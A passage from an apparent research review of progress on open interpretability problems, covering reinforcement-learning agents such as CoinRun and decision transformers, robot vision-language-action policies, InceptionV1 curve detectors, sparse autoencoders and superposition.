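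To find out what this estimate depends on, they used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations behind it. Let A be the activations of a hidden layer and F the rest of the network, which turns them into a value. Their method, integrated gradients, raises all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's effect along the way:

attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

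The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. If F multiplies two activations, 2 and 3, its value is 6, and the method credits each activation with 3. The credits always add up to F(A) − F(0).

The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group the attributions into a few patterns. Several of these corresponded to objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value and hazards usually lowered it. The researchers then edited the weights so that later layers could no longer use the buzzsaw pattern. In a test on 10,000 levels, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

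Nearly all the interpretable features were in the third of the five convolutional layers, which locates objects. CoinRun randomises the positions of objects, but it uses a small set of pictures and a few fixed rules. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as simple patterns or whole objects, if and only if its training examples vary enough at that level. To test this, they varied the number of game levels used for training and trained two networks for each number. Two people then judged how interpretable the features were. The table gives the averages.

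| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements are noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped judging when the trend seemed clear. The researchers considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

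This same network also misgeneralises. When jbkjr and Langosco (2021) moved the coin in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, the network ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The attributions had shown coins raising the value, so anyone who relied on them would probably have predicted the wrong behaviour. *Understanding RL Vision* contains a likely reason. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every training level, so the network can assign the value to either one, or split it in any proportion, and get the same total.

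When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the attribution on the altered levels, coins generally no longer raised the value. Some features that responded to coins also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one complete run, the value rose far more when the agent was about to reach the end wall than when it saw the coin. They called some of these results inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who had led the 2020 study, replied that the altered levels came from a different version of the game, which lacked the speed indicator that the network had learned to use. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on altered ones, and also checking whether the coin feature was less active on the altered levels or mattered less to the later layers.

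Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came closer to an answer while studying a different problem, how to get a CoinRun agent to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. To see how well this could work, they trained a helper network on the altered levels to decide when an expert should take over. Given the image, the helper called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. Given only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges.

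Trinh and colleagues tested one late layer, which is too little to support their suggestion that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The 2020 study found its coin feature much earlier in a similar network. Still, their result suggests a practical test that a researcher could run on still pictures before letting the agent play an altered level. If the coin's position is missing from the layers that determine the move, the agent can't be heading for the coin. Nobody seems to have run this test, and problem 8.7 remains open.

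The failure was easier to prevent than to predict. Langosco and colleagues found that it became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to find them throughout the level. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on the altered levels without reward information, and went back for a coin where the standard agent got stuck. These methods work once somebody knows which feature of the training levels is misleading, which problem 8.7 was meant to find out.

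The two tiny gridworld networks in problem 8.6 seem to have had no follow-up, even though they should have been easier to analyse than CoinRun.

### Decision transformers and learning from context

Joseph Bloom's decision-transformer study, which the public tracker lists under problem 8.8, began as a project for the ARENA training programme. The task was a gridworld with moving obstacles, where reaching a green square gave a reward of 1 and hitting a wall or an obstacle gave a reward of -1. Bloom trained an agent with PPO, recorded its good and bad games, and trained small transformers to continue such games given a target reward.

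The version he analysed has one layer and two attention heads, and takes only the agent's current view and the target as input. With a target of 0.9, the agent walks to the green square. With a target of 0, it avoids both the square and the obstacles, and with a target of −1, it avoids the square and runs into obstacles.

Bloom left out some of the usual non-linear steps so he could split the network's preference for moving forward over turning right into a sum of contributions. One contribution comes directly from the square ahead. The environment represents each square with an object code and a colour code, and the network in effect multiplies the object code by 0.27 and the colour code by −0.742.

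| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This part of the network steers the agent away from walls and toward the goal, but on its own it would also steer the agent into an obstacle. When the target reward is high and an obstacle is ahead, one attention head corrects this by attending less to the target and more to the view, which lowers the score for moving forward. When Bloom removed this head, the agent ran into obstacles even with a target of 0.9. Removing the other head made the agent enter the green square from above with a target of −1.

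The codes also explain why early versions of the network that had learned to avoid obstacles avoided the goal too. An obstacle is coded as 6 and the goal as 8, so an obstacle gives the network an input three-quarters as large as the goal's.

Bloom described the study as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. It explains several behaviours of one network, so it partly answers problem 8.8. But the network's input covers only the present, so the study can't show how decision transformers use a history of play, which is their most distinctive ability.

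For problem 8.9, on algorithm distillation, *RL interpretability* includes an April 2023 note that Victor Levoso and others were rebuilding the model, but no result. The nearest later study is *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its agent is a six-layer transformer that sorts coloured shapes into four buckets. Each game uses one of two hidden rules. For example, a circle belongs in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent can find out which rule applies only by trying a move and seeing whether the game accepts it. Its weights don't change during play, so when it switches rules after a rejection, it must be using the history it has just read.

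Tan and colleagues trained an SAE on the agent's activations and looked for features that were at least 80% precise, meaning that when the feature was active, the agent chose a given bucket at least 80% of the time. Together, these features covered every decision involving each bucket. But when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time on average, because the features had different false alarms, which added up across the group. The SAE was also trained to predict the agent's action scores, so the training itself produced some of the match between features and actions.

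Some individual features are easier to interpret. One is active when the agent opens a game by sending a circle to bucket 1, a guess that succeeds about half the time. Problem 8.9 is still open, however, because Tan and colleagues did not change such a feature to see whether the agent would switch rules, and because their agent chooses between two rules it saw in training, whereas an algorithm-distillation model has to improve at a task it has never seen.

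### Models trained on human feedback

Problems 8.10 to 8.13 concern language models tuned to human preferences, and language-model researchers could take them over easily. Tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, and a reward model is usually a language model that outputs a score instead of a word. If it gives two answers scores of r_A and r_B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

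P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore mean a 73% chance. Researchers can study such a model with text and the tools they already use on other language models, without a game or simulated environment.

Nanda wanted to use interpretability to understand the result of training, but some of the later work uses it as part of the training. *SAEPO* (2026) applies to reinforcement learning on models that produce text one token (roughly a word) at a time. When a whole answer earns a single reward, it is hard to know which tokens deserve the credit. The method trains an SAE beforehand, freezes it, and uses its features to divide the credit among the tokens.

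Other researchers study what language models do when they act as agents. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines agents that hallucinate elements of web pages. It notes that most successful explanations of language models come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that agents add further difficulties. These are similar to the ones Nanda expected with game-playing agents, but they now occur in models that people use for work.

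The tracker lists no results for any of the four problems, and it still lists the CarperAI model in 8.10 as "forthcoming". But it misses so much work on language models that the lack of entries is weak evidence about how much progress there has been. The absorption has probably hurt work on 8.13, which is to train and interpret a toy model with one or two layers. Researchers who can study a widely used tuned model have less reason to build a toy model, though a toy model would offer the best chance of a complete explanation.

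### Small agents and their training

The research on the maze-solving mouse also partly answers problem 8.15, on interpreting a policy-gradient agent in a gridworld. In larger games, a practical difficulty is training an agent that plays well enough to be worth interpreting. The research group EleutherAI, for example, wanted a PPO agent that could chop wood in the open-source game Minetest. To make the task learnable, the group held one of the agent's actions fixed and rewarded intermediate steps before interpreting the policy.

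DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* addresses Q-learning (problem 8.18). DuPlessie trained a network of fewer than 880,000 parameters to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, then trained an SAE on the 512 activations of its last hidden layer. The SAE has 2,048 features and keeps the 50 strongest for each frame. One feature is active on 1.05% of frames, when Ms. Pacman is moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it discourages turning back.

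About 80% of the features never became active in 1,000 test games. In each frame, 50 of the remaining 410 or so are active, so the average remaining feature is active on about 12% of frames. By DuPlessie's rule of thumb, features active on more than 10% of frames are unlikely to be interpretable. Activation rates vary widely, and many features fall in the promising range, but the two that DuPlessie describes in detail may not be typical.

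The other feature is active only when the player is losing its last life. The game ignores the joystick at that point, so DuPlessie concludes that the network learned the concept without any benefit. However, a Q-learning network has to estimate future reward, which is zero after the last life, so recognising the end of the game should make its estimates more accurate. If that is why the network learned the feature, the feature should lower the estimates for all nine joystick positions.

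Nanda suspected in problem 8.19 that agents contain "vestigial organs", so a useless feature would have been interesting. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would compare a finished agent's circuits with those of a network trained to copy it. Bloom trained a transformer on a PPO agent's games, but the games came from every stage of that agent's training, and he analysed only the transformer.

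Brown and Young found that early training still affects agents' behaviour after retraining. Many of their agents had learned to find an object of one shape and colour in a maze, and then a different object. To predict which objects an agent will prefer, they give each feature a value and add up the values of each object's features. In the simplest version of their model, training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features equally until their sum reaches a fixed level.

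Suppose the level is 2 and the agent trains on a red cross. "Red" and "cross" each end at 1. If the next goal is a red ring, its value starts at 1 because it is red, so "red" rises to 1.5 and "ring" to 0.5. The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red ring 2, so the agent should still prefer the cross, even though it trained on the ring most recently.

The full model also lets some features count more than others, and shape generally matters more than colour. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, and it predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The model successfully predicts goals in unfamiliar mazes, but from the agent's training history rather than its activations. The result also doesn't confirm the vestigial-organ idea, because a preference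 that still affects behaviour is not vestigial.

Problem 8.20 is to follow an agent's development through its training, and the Sokoban studies, which did this for planning, are the best answer so far. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, tracks behaviour instead of circuits. Koopman methods describe a complicated system by simple linear rules, after adding extra variables (here, the states at several recent steps). Redman fits these rules to recorded games:

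z_(t+1) = A z_t + B u_t

Here z_t is the expanded description of the game at step t and u_t is the agent's action. Redman uses the fitted rules to measure stability and controllability. The largest eigenvalue of A, in absolute value, measures stability. If it is 0.9, a disturbance shrinks to 35% of its original size in ten steps, and if it is 1.1, the disturbance grows to 2.6 times that size. Controllability measures how much of the state the actions can affect, either directly or through later steps. For example, an engine that directly changes only a cart's speed also controls its position, because the speed changes the position one step later.

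In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Redman trained 25 networks with a policy-gradient method called A2C. Their reward barely changed in the first 1,000 rounds of training, but stability and controllability were both improving towards the end of that period. When Redman trained networks for another 1,000 rounds, the reward rose greatly, so the measurements had shown progress that was not yet visible in the reward. But in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed arm upwards, better agents were less stable. A researcher therefore needs to know what good play looks like before treating a change in either measurement as progress. Neither measurement identifies what changed inside the network.

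### Robot policies built on vision-language models

Problem 8.21 let researchers choose an agent from any other paper, and they have since done a good deal of work on robot policies. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a model trained on pictures and text, then learns to imitate recorded robot movements. It therefore learns mostly from demonstrations rather than rewards, and much of what researchers know about language models applies to it.

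Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied two of these models, OpenVLA and π0. The output of a feed-forward layer in a transformer is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the activation of one neuron:

FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) · w_i

Each vector w_i also makes a set of words more likely as output, so a researcher can label the neuron by reading those words. Häon and colleagues sampled ten vectors from every layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it was built on. The share of vectors with recognisable themes was similar in both models. The concepts from the original training had survived, although a VLA outputs only codes for movements.

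The method for steering the robot fixes the activations of 10 or 20 neurons with a shared theme, such as "fast", at a high value. In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 27.73% further on average with "fast" neurons fixed this way than with "slow" ones. The effect varied a lot between settings, and the reported range of effect sizes extends slightly below zero.

Results on a real arm were mixed. When the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, activating "low" neurons produced lower paths than any other condition, including adding the word "low" to the instruction. Activating "high" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done at each step. Activating "slow" neurons made these recorded movements smaller, but activating "fast" neurons did not make them larger. Because the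 arm never carried out the steered movements, this test is weaker evidence that steering could slow a robot down through a whole task.

Häon and colleagues avoided SAEs because training one takes a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics. Others have since tried them. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) used 500 robot runs to train an SAE with 2,048 features and look for patterns linked to success and failure. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) scores features against events in the robot's behaviour, and warns against assuming that the features will correspond to clean concepts.

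Ahmed, Nag and colleagues report the strongest results in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). They fix a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They name a feature after a concept only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active, and keep the name only if this also holds in runs not used for naming. They then hold a feature at a high level while the robot moves. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25% to 92–100% for 12 of 14 movement concepts.

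They also use the features to detect failures. On π0.5, a later version of π0, the detector scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector that used the raw activations scored 0.988, so the features barely improved the score, though they halved the false alarms. The main advantage of the features is that they can suggest a cause. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If "gripper closing next" is active and "gripper near bowl" is not, the system reports that the policy decided too early. Checking whether such an explanation is right is much harder than checking whether the robot failed.

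These results conflict with an earlier study by Swann and colleagues. According to Ahmed and colleagues, that study found that most SAE features in VLAs are memorised, meaning that they respond only to a few particular scenes or runs. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200. The diversity hypothesis from CoinRun would explain this well, since robot datasets are small and repetitive. Ahmed and colleagues instead attribute it to the method, because Swann's team averaged all the activations from a frame before training the SAE. When Ahmed's team kept the activations separate, they found many features whose names still fit on an unseen task. If they are right, the models already had general features and a lack of diversity was not the obstacle. But the two teams also tested generality differently, and applying both tests to the same features would show how much of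 the disagreement comes from that.

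## How far has the work on InceptionV1 circuits been carried?

The image problems built on more established work than the agent problems did. In 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, mostly at OpenAI, published a series of articles on InceptionV1 called the Circuits thread. Eight of Nanda's 18 image problems involve extending that work, and four of those mention the curve detectors, a small group of neurons.

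### Feature visualisation

In ordinary training, a computer keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation does the reverse, changing the image to excite a chosen neuron. Each step is

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values, a is the neuron's activation and η is a small step size. The gradient ∂a/∂x is how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter. If a neuron has only two input pixels, with weights of 2 and −1, the gradient is (2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, one step brightens the first pixel by 0.2 and darkens the second by 0.1, which raises the activation by 0.5. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so the computer recalculates it at every step.

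Feature visualisation helps researchers avoid the common mistake of misjudging what a neuron detects from photographs alone. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 in layer mixed3b, a curve detector, show clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might call it a clock detector. Feature visualisation produces a bare curve. Everything in that image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the image is evidence about cause as well as correlation. Later researchers have tested how far such images can be trusted.

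### What the curve detectors respond to

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b that respond most strongly to curves at different angles. (Nanda counts eight in a post.) When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron's activation gradually fell and the next neuron's rose.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how neuron 379 had responded to them. Images that strongly activated it nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong responses are rare, and the neuron is inactive at about 89% of positions. If each image is weighted by the activation it causes, images with clear or imperfect curves account for 55% of the total.

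The researchers suspected that many of the other images contained curves too faint for Cammarata to notice. When they visualised which earlier neurons had excited neuron 379, faint curves appeared. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of those earlier neurons detect lines and curves, so visualising them may produce curves even when an image contains none.

Drawn curves gave clearer results because the researchers could choose each curve's angle and radius. Some simple drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. The neurons' activations did not depend on colour or brightness, but barely visible changes in angle or radius could move them by several standard deviations.

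### How the network builds a curve detector

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced InceptionV1's curve detectors back to the previous layer, mixed3a, which contains line detectors and simpler curve detectors. A curve is a series of short, nearly straight pieces, each at a slightly different angle. A curve detector therefore needs positive weights from the line detector that matches the curve's angle at each point, and negative weights from detectors of lines that would cross the curve.

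As an example with invented weights, suppose a curve detector looks at four positions in a square. It should respond to a quarter-circle that rises from the lower left, bends at the upper left and leaves through the upper right. It gives a weight of +1 to the vertical-line detector at the lower left, the rising-diagonal detector at the upper left and the horizontal-line detector at the upper right. It gives a weight of −1 to the detectors of lines at right angles to these, and adds a constant of −2.

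| Image | Lower left | Upper left | Upper right | Total with constant | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarter-circle | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| A vertical line on the left | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The quarter-circle turned by 180° | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

One matching piece isn't enough to overcome the constant, so the vertical line has no effect. The reversed curve produces the most negative total, as it does in the real network. Rotating the whole pattern of weights by 90° gives a detector for the next quarter-circle.

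In InceptionV1, each connection between two such neurons is a 5 × 5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that when an early curve detector and a later one prefer similar angles, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve. When the two prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative. These grids are slightly simplified, because the network does the calculation in two stages, which the researchers multiplied together, ignoring a ReLU between them.

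To test this account, Olah wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers without copying any from InceptionV1, and Cammarata expanded it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the handmade neurons respond much like the natural ones to drawn curves over a range of angles and radii. *200 COP in MI* puts the circuit at roughly 50,000 parameters and says that inserting the handmade neurons into the network mostly restored its performance. The handmade neurons did less well with colours and textures.

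### Four problems about curves and hand-coding

Nobody seems to have published an attempt at problem 7.4, improving the handmade detectors, or 7.5, hand-coding other circuits. Work on 7.4 could examine combing, an effect that researchers described in 2020 but left unexplained, in which curve detectors also respond to small lines sticking out at right angles from the curve. Combing might help the network recognise wheels or fur, or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. Someone could hand-code one set of detectors with combing and one without, and see which better preserves the network's accuracy on wheels and furry animals.

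The handmade circuit shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses only that algorithm. *Zoom In* mentions many smaller weights whose role nobody understood. Causal scrubbing (problem 7.6) would measure how much those weights matter. A researcher would run the network on an image with a curve, then replace the activations of the important line and curve detectors with those from a second image of the same curve in other colours. All the other activations would come from an unrelated image. If the explanation is complete, neuron 379 should respond as before.

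No result for problem 7.6 seems to exist. The tracker lists none, which is weak evidence by itself, but later papers on InceptionV1 that discuss the Circuits articles don't mention one either. Images are hard to control precisely, as Nanda expected. Turner's team avoided this difficulty by generating matched mazes, and the drawn curves from 2020 offer the same control. Drawings would make the test easier, however, because weights that deal with fur or texture have little effect on a plain drawn curve.

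Problem 7.14 was to retrain InceptionV1, save copies during training, and see whether curve detectors appear suddenly. Researchers were already asking in 2020 when meaningful features form, but there seems to be no published answer for this network. The closest results are from agents. For example, McGrath's team saw chess concepts appear quite abruptly in AlphaZero.

The experiment needs no new method. A researcher could show each saved copy the drawn curves and plot how strongly its neurons prefer curves to straight lines. But a count of neurons that pass some threshold can jump even when the weights change smoothly, so the researcher would also need to plot the weights.

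### The missing curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* reports two large gaps and some smaller ones in the angles covered by the ten curve detectors, and suggests that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help fill them. Neurons that respond to several different things were the main obstacle to extending the work. *Zoom In* describes one in the layer mixed4e that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for up to 25 relationships.

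In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the Circuits researchers had catalogued. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had channels, and was trained on about 5 billion sets of activations, taken from ten positions per image. Most positions show background and cause only weak activations, so Gorton sampled positions with strong activations more often.

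When Gorton tested the resulting features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves in several of the gaps, at angles no single neuron responded to, so the network had been detecting those curves with combinations of neurons. The paper plots only some of the new detectors, so it doesn't show how many there are.

One double curve neuron, number 359, contributed mainly to three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each angle, and the third was another double curve detector. Gorton suspected the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. The double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single features rose. The simultaneous rise is decent evidence that the double feature was standing in for the other two, because a higher penalty tends to weaken features in general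 and so could explain only the fall.

Other neurons split into simpler parts. A neuron that detected boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. The Circuits researchers had been unable to classify one neuron in the second layer, which turned out to contribute to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes.

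These results answer much of problem 7.8, on polysemantic neurons, for the early layers. But Gorton calls the paper a very early report, and it presents examples without measuring what share of neurons splits so neatly. It also covers only part of mixed3b. From mixed3a onwards, each layer runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches. To save computing power, Gorton trained the mixed3b autoencoder only on the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where curve detectors are concentrated. In a later autoencoder for the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch, so the original autoencoder must have missed features that are spread across branches.

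*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this work to the middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. The 5 × 5 branches contained many animal features, some for particular poses and others for body parts or dog breeds. Neither paper reports what happens to the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, which would be an obvious test case.

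### Families of related features

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes many families like the curve detectors. Equivariance means that changing the input changes the activations in a matching, predictable way, as rotation does for the curve detectors. Early layers also contain families that detect different colours and families that detect boundaries between fine and coarse patterns (described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*). In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common, and mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, become more common. Some pairs are looser, such as a detector for a human beside an animal and one for the two in reverse order.

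Olah's team found these families by inspecting neurons. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, found them automatically in mixed3b. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations for one image and is trained to predict the activations for many transformed versions of that image. Gorton used 32 versions: 16 rotations, each with and without a mirror reflection.

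With only four rotations, one can write a curve feature as (A, B, C, D), where A is the set of predicted activations for the original image, B for the image after a quarter turn, and so on. The feature for a curve a quarter turn away is then (B, C, D, A). Shifting one list by a single place gives the other, which identifies the two features as members of a family. A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so a line feature is (A, B, A, B). To compare two features i and j, Gorton tries every transformation g in the set G and keeps the best match:

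S_ij = max over g in G of cos(f_i, g(f_j))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. When Gorton mapped the features using these scores, they formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah's team had proposed. One cluster ranged gradually from sharp corners to gentler dents.

The group crosscoder's clusters were clearer than those from an ordinary autoencoder, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the crosscoder's map used the score that allows for rotation, while the autoencoder's used a plain cosine, which treats curves at different angles as unrelated. Gorton shows convincingly that the method can sort known families, but we can't tell from the maps how much of the improvement comes from the crosscoder itself. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* applies a related idea to synthetic images and finds that a single matrix can explain how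 an autoencoder's activations change as the images rotate.

Problem 7.7 was about late layers, where the families are likely to be more conceptual, but mixed3b is an early layer. Bozoukov found features in mixed4b and mixed4c for animals facing or positioned to the left and right, which extends the mirrored pairs from 2020. This only partly answers 7.7, because the evidence consists of examples and these are still middle layers.

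Group crosscoders could search for mirrored pairs in later layers too, but they need a transformation that a computer can apply to any picture. A computer can easily mirror a photograph of a dog, but turning the dog into a human without changing anything else is much harder.

### Separate detectors or a continuous ring?

Angles vary continuously, so the network may not contain a definite number of curve detectors. In *Group Crosscoders*, Gorton mentions evidence, posted on social media, that the curve features form a manifold, which would be something like a ring in activation space where each point represents an angle. The features an autoencoder finds might then be samples from the ring, and larger autoencoders could keep finding "missing" detectors between them.

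*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines this possibility. Suppose a ring of radius 1 lies in a layer with two units, and an autoencoder has features pointing up, down, left and right. These four features can reproduce every point on the ring. But the point halfway between up and right needs a strength of about 0.71 from each of two features, or 1.41 in total, whereas a single feature pointing straight at it needs only 1. The sparsity penalty, which grows with this total, therefore rewards adding more features around the ring.

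The danger is that the autoencoder spends its features on the ring and overlooks rarer things. In Michaud and colleagues' model, α measures how quickly features become rarer down the list from most to least common, and β measures how quickly the loss on one manifold falls as it receives more features. If β is smaller than α, the number of different things D that an autoencoder with N features discovers grows as

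D ∝ N^((1 + β)/(1 + α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, an autoencoder ten times as large discovers only about five times as much (10^0.7). In one simulation with a single troublesome manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million features discovered only 3 million things.

It is unclear whether this happens in real networks. In the toy experiments, autoencoders stopped adding directions early if the points also varied in strength, as responses to real curves do. In an autoencoder with 7,680 features for InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, a meaningful fraction of features had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, as they would on a finely divided ring. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the neighbours may just be duplicates, which this kind of training does little to prevent. Testing the neighbours on drawn curves could settle the question, since duplicates would respond most strongly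 to the same angle, while points on a ring would respond most strongly to slightly different ones.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which now includes Olah, seems to have published no InceptionV1 experiments in 2025 or 2026. It has studied manifolds, but in language models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines the geometry of a counting task.

### Superposition and adversarial examples

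An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested a link between these examples and superposition, because small networks that stored more features per dimension were easier to fool. The proposed mechanism is that small changes to many features add up to a large change in another. If a target feature's direction overlaps by 0.05 with those of 100 other features, raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the target, but raising all 100 adds 0.5, which may be enough to activate it. Ordinary images rarely produce such a combination, but an attacker can search for one.

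Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks to represent 100 features with 20 units, and varied how often each feature was present, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features were stored in opposite pairs. They then trained new networks partly on adversarial examples, which made the networks less vulnerable and reduced their superposition.

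The evidence from a real classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can measure its superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network that other researchers had hardened against attacks of different sizes. The more robust the version, the more accurately an autoencoder with a fixed number of active features could reconstruct its activations. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. But robust training might instead make the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make reconstruction easier even if the number of features per dimension in use stayed the same.

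They also found that adversarial images activate more features. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under an attack that alters the image in many small steps, but only to 128 under a cruder one-step attack. This fits the mechanism, though autoencoders may also activate more features on any image unlike those they were trained on. The evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples is strong for the toy networks and suggestive for ResNet18. The evidence for the paper's bolder suggestion, that superposition may be the main cause, is weak.

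InceptionV1's curve detectors would be a good place to test in detail how adversarial attacks work, because researchers know what these neurons respond to and can trace them back to the pixels. *Curve Detectors* proposed studying attacks on single neurons for this reason. With Gorton's features, a researcher could now check whether an attack on one curve detector works by activating the features that overlap with it.

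### Looking for more circuits

Problem 7.9 was an open-ended search of the weights for circuits, so it has no final answer. The best-known circuit beyond curves dates from 2020. Over several layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, then combines them into neurons that respond to both. Removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right, which supports this reading of the weights.

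Later researchers have mostly used features or automatic searches instead of browsing neurons. Shortly before Nanda's list appeared, *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) offered a way to extract circuits by removing connections that a chosen feature doesn't need. Bozoukov traced a circuit by deleting the activations most closely related to a feature and finding what changed most in the next layer. Features for left- and right-facing animals in mixed4b led to one for animal faces in mixed4c, which led to three for dog fur and legs in mixed4d. The chain is plausible, but it's a single example that follows only the largest effects, so it doesn't show how much of the animal-face feature the two earlier features explain.

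Problem 7.15 asked whether activation patching works on InceptionV1. Researchers have deleted activations in the network and got sensible results, but deletion is a different intervention from patching. According to *EXP-CAM* (2025), Rajaram and colleagues extended automatic circuit discovery to vision models in 2024 and used targeted edits to change predictions. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracts circuits from large vision transformers, and editing those circuits reduced by more than 90% the success of attacks that put misleading text in a picture. Interventions of this general kind therefore work on image models, but nobody seems to have published the plain version of the experiment, which would patch InceptionV1's activations between two nearly identical photographs.

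## What has been learned about vision transformers, CLIP and image generators?

Much of the later work on image models is about networks newer than InceptionV1. It came largely from Meta and university groups, including ones at Berkeley and Harvard, rather than from people working through Nanda's list. But vision transformers have much the same parts as language models, so these researchers could borrow methods from language-model research, including some of Nanda's.

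### CLIP and its multimodal neurons

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, so pictures and captions share one space. CLIP scores the match between an image I and a caption t by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

sim(I, t) = M_image(I) · M_text(t) / (‖M_image(I)‖ ‖M_text(t)‖)

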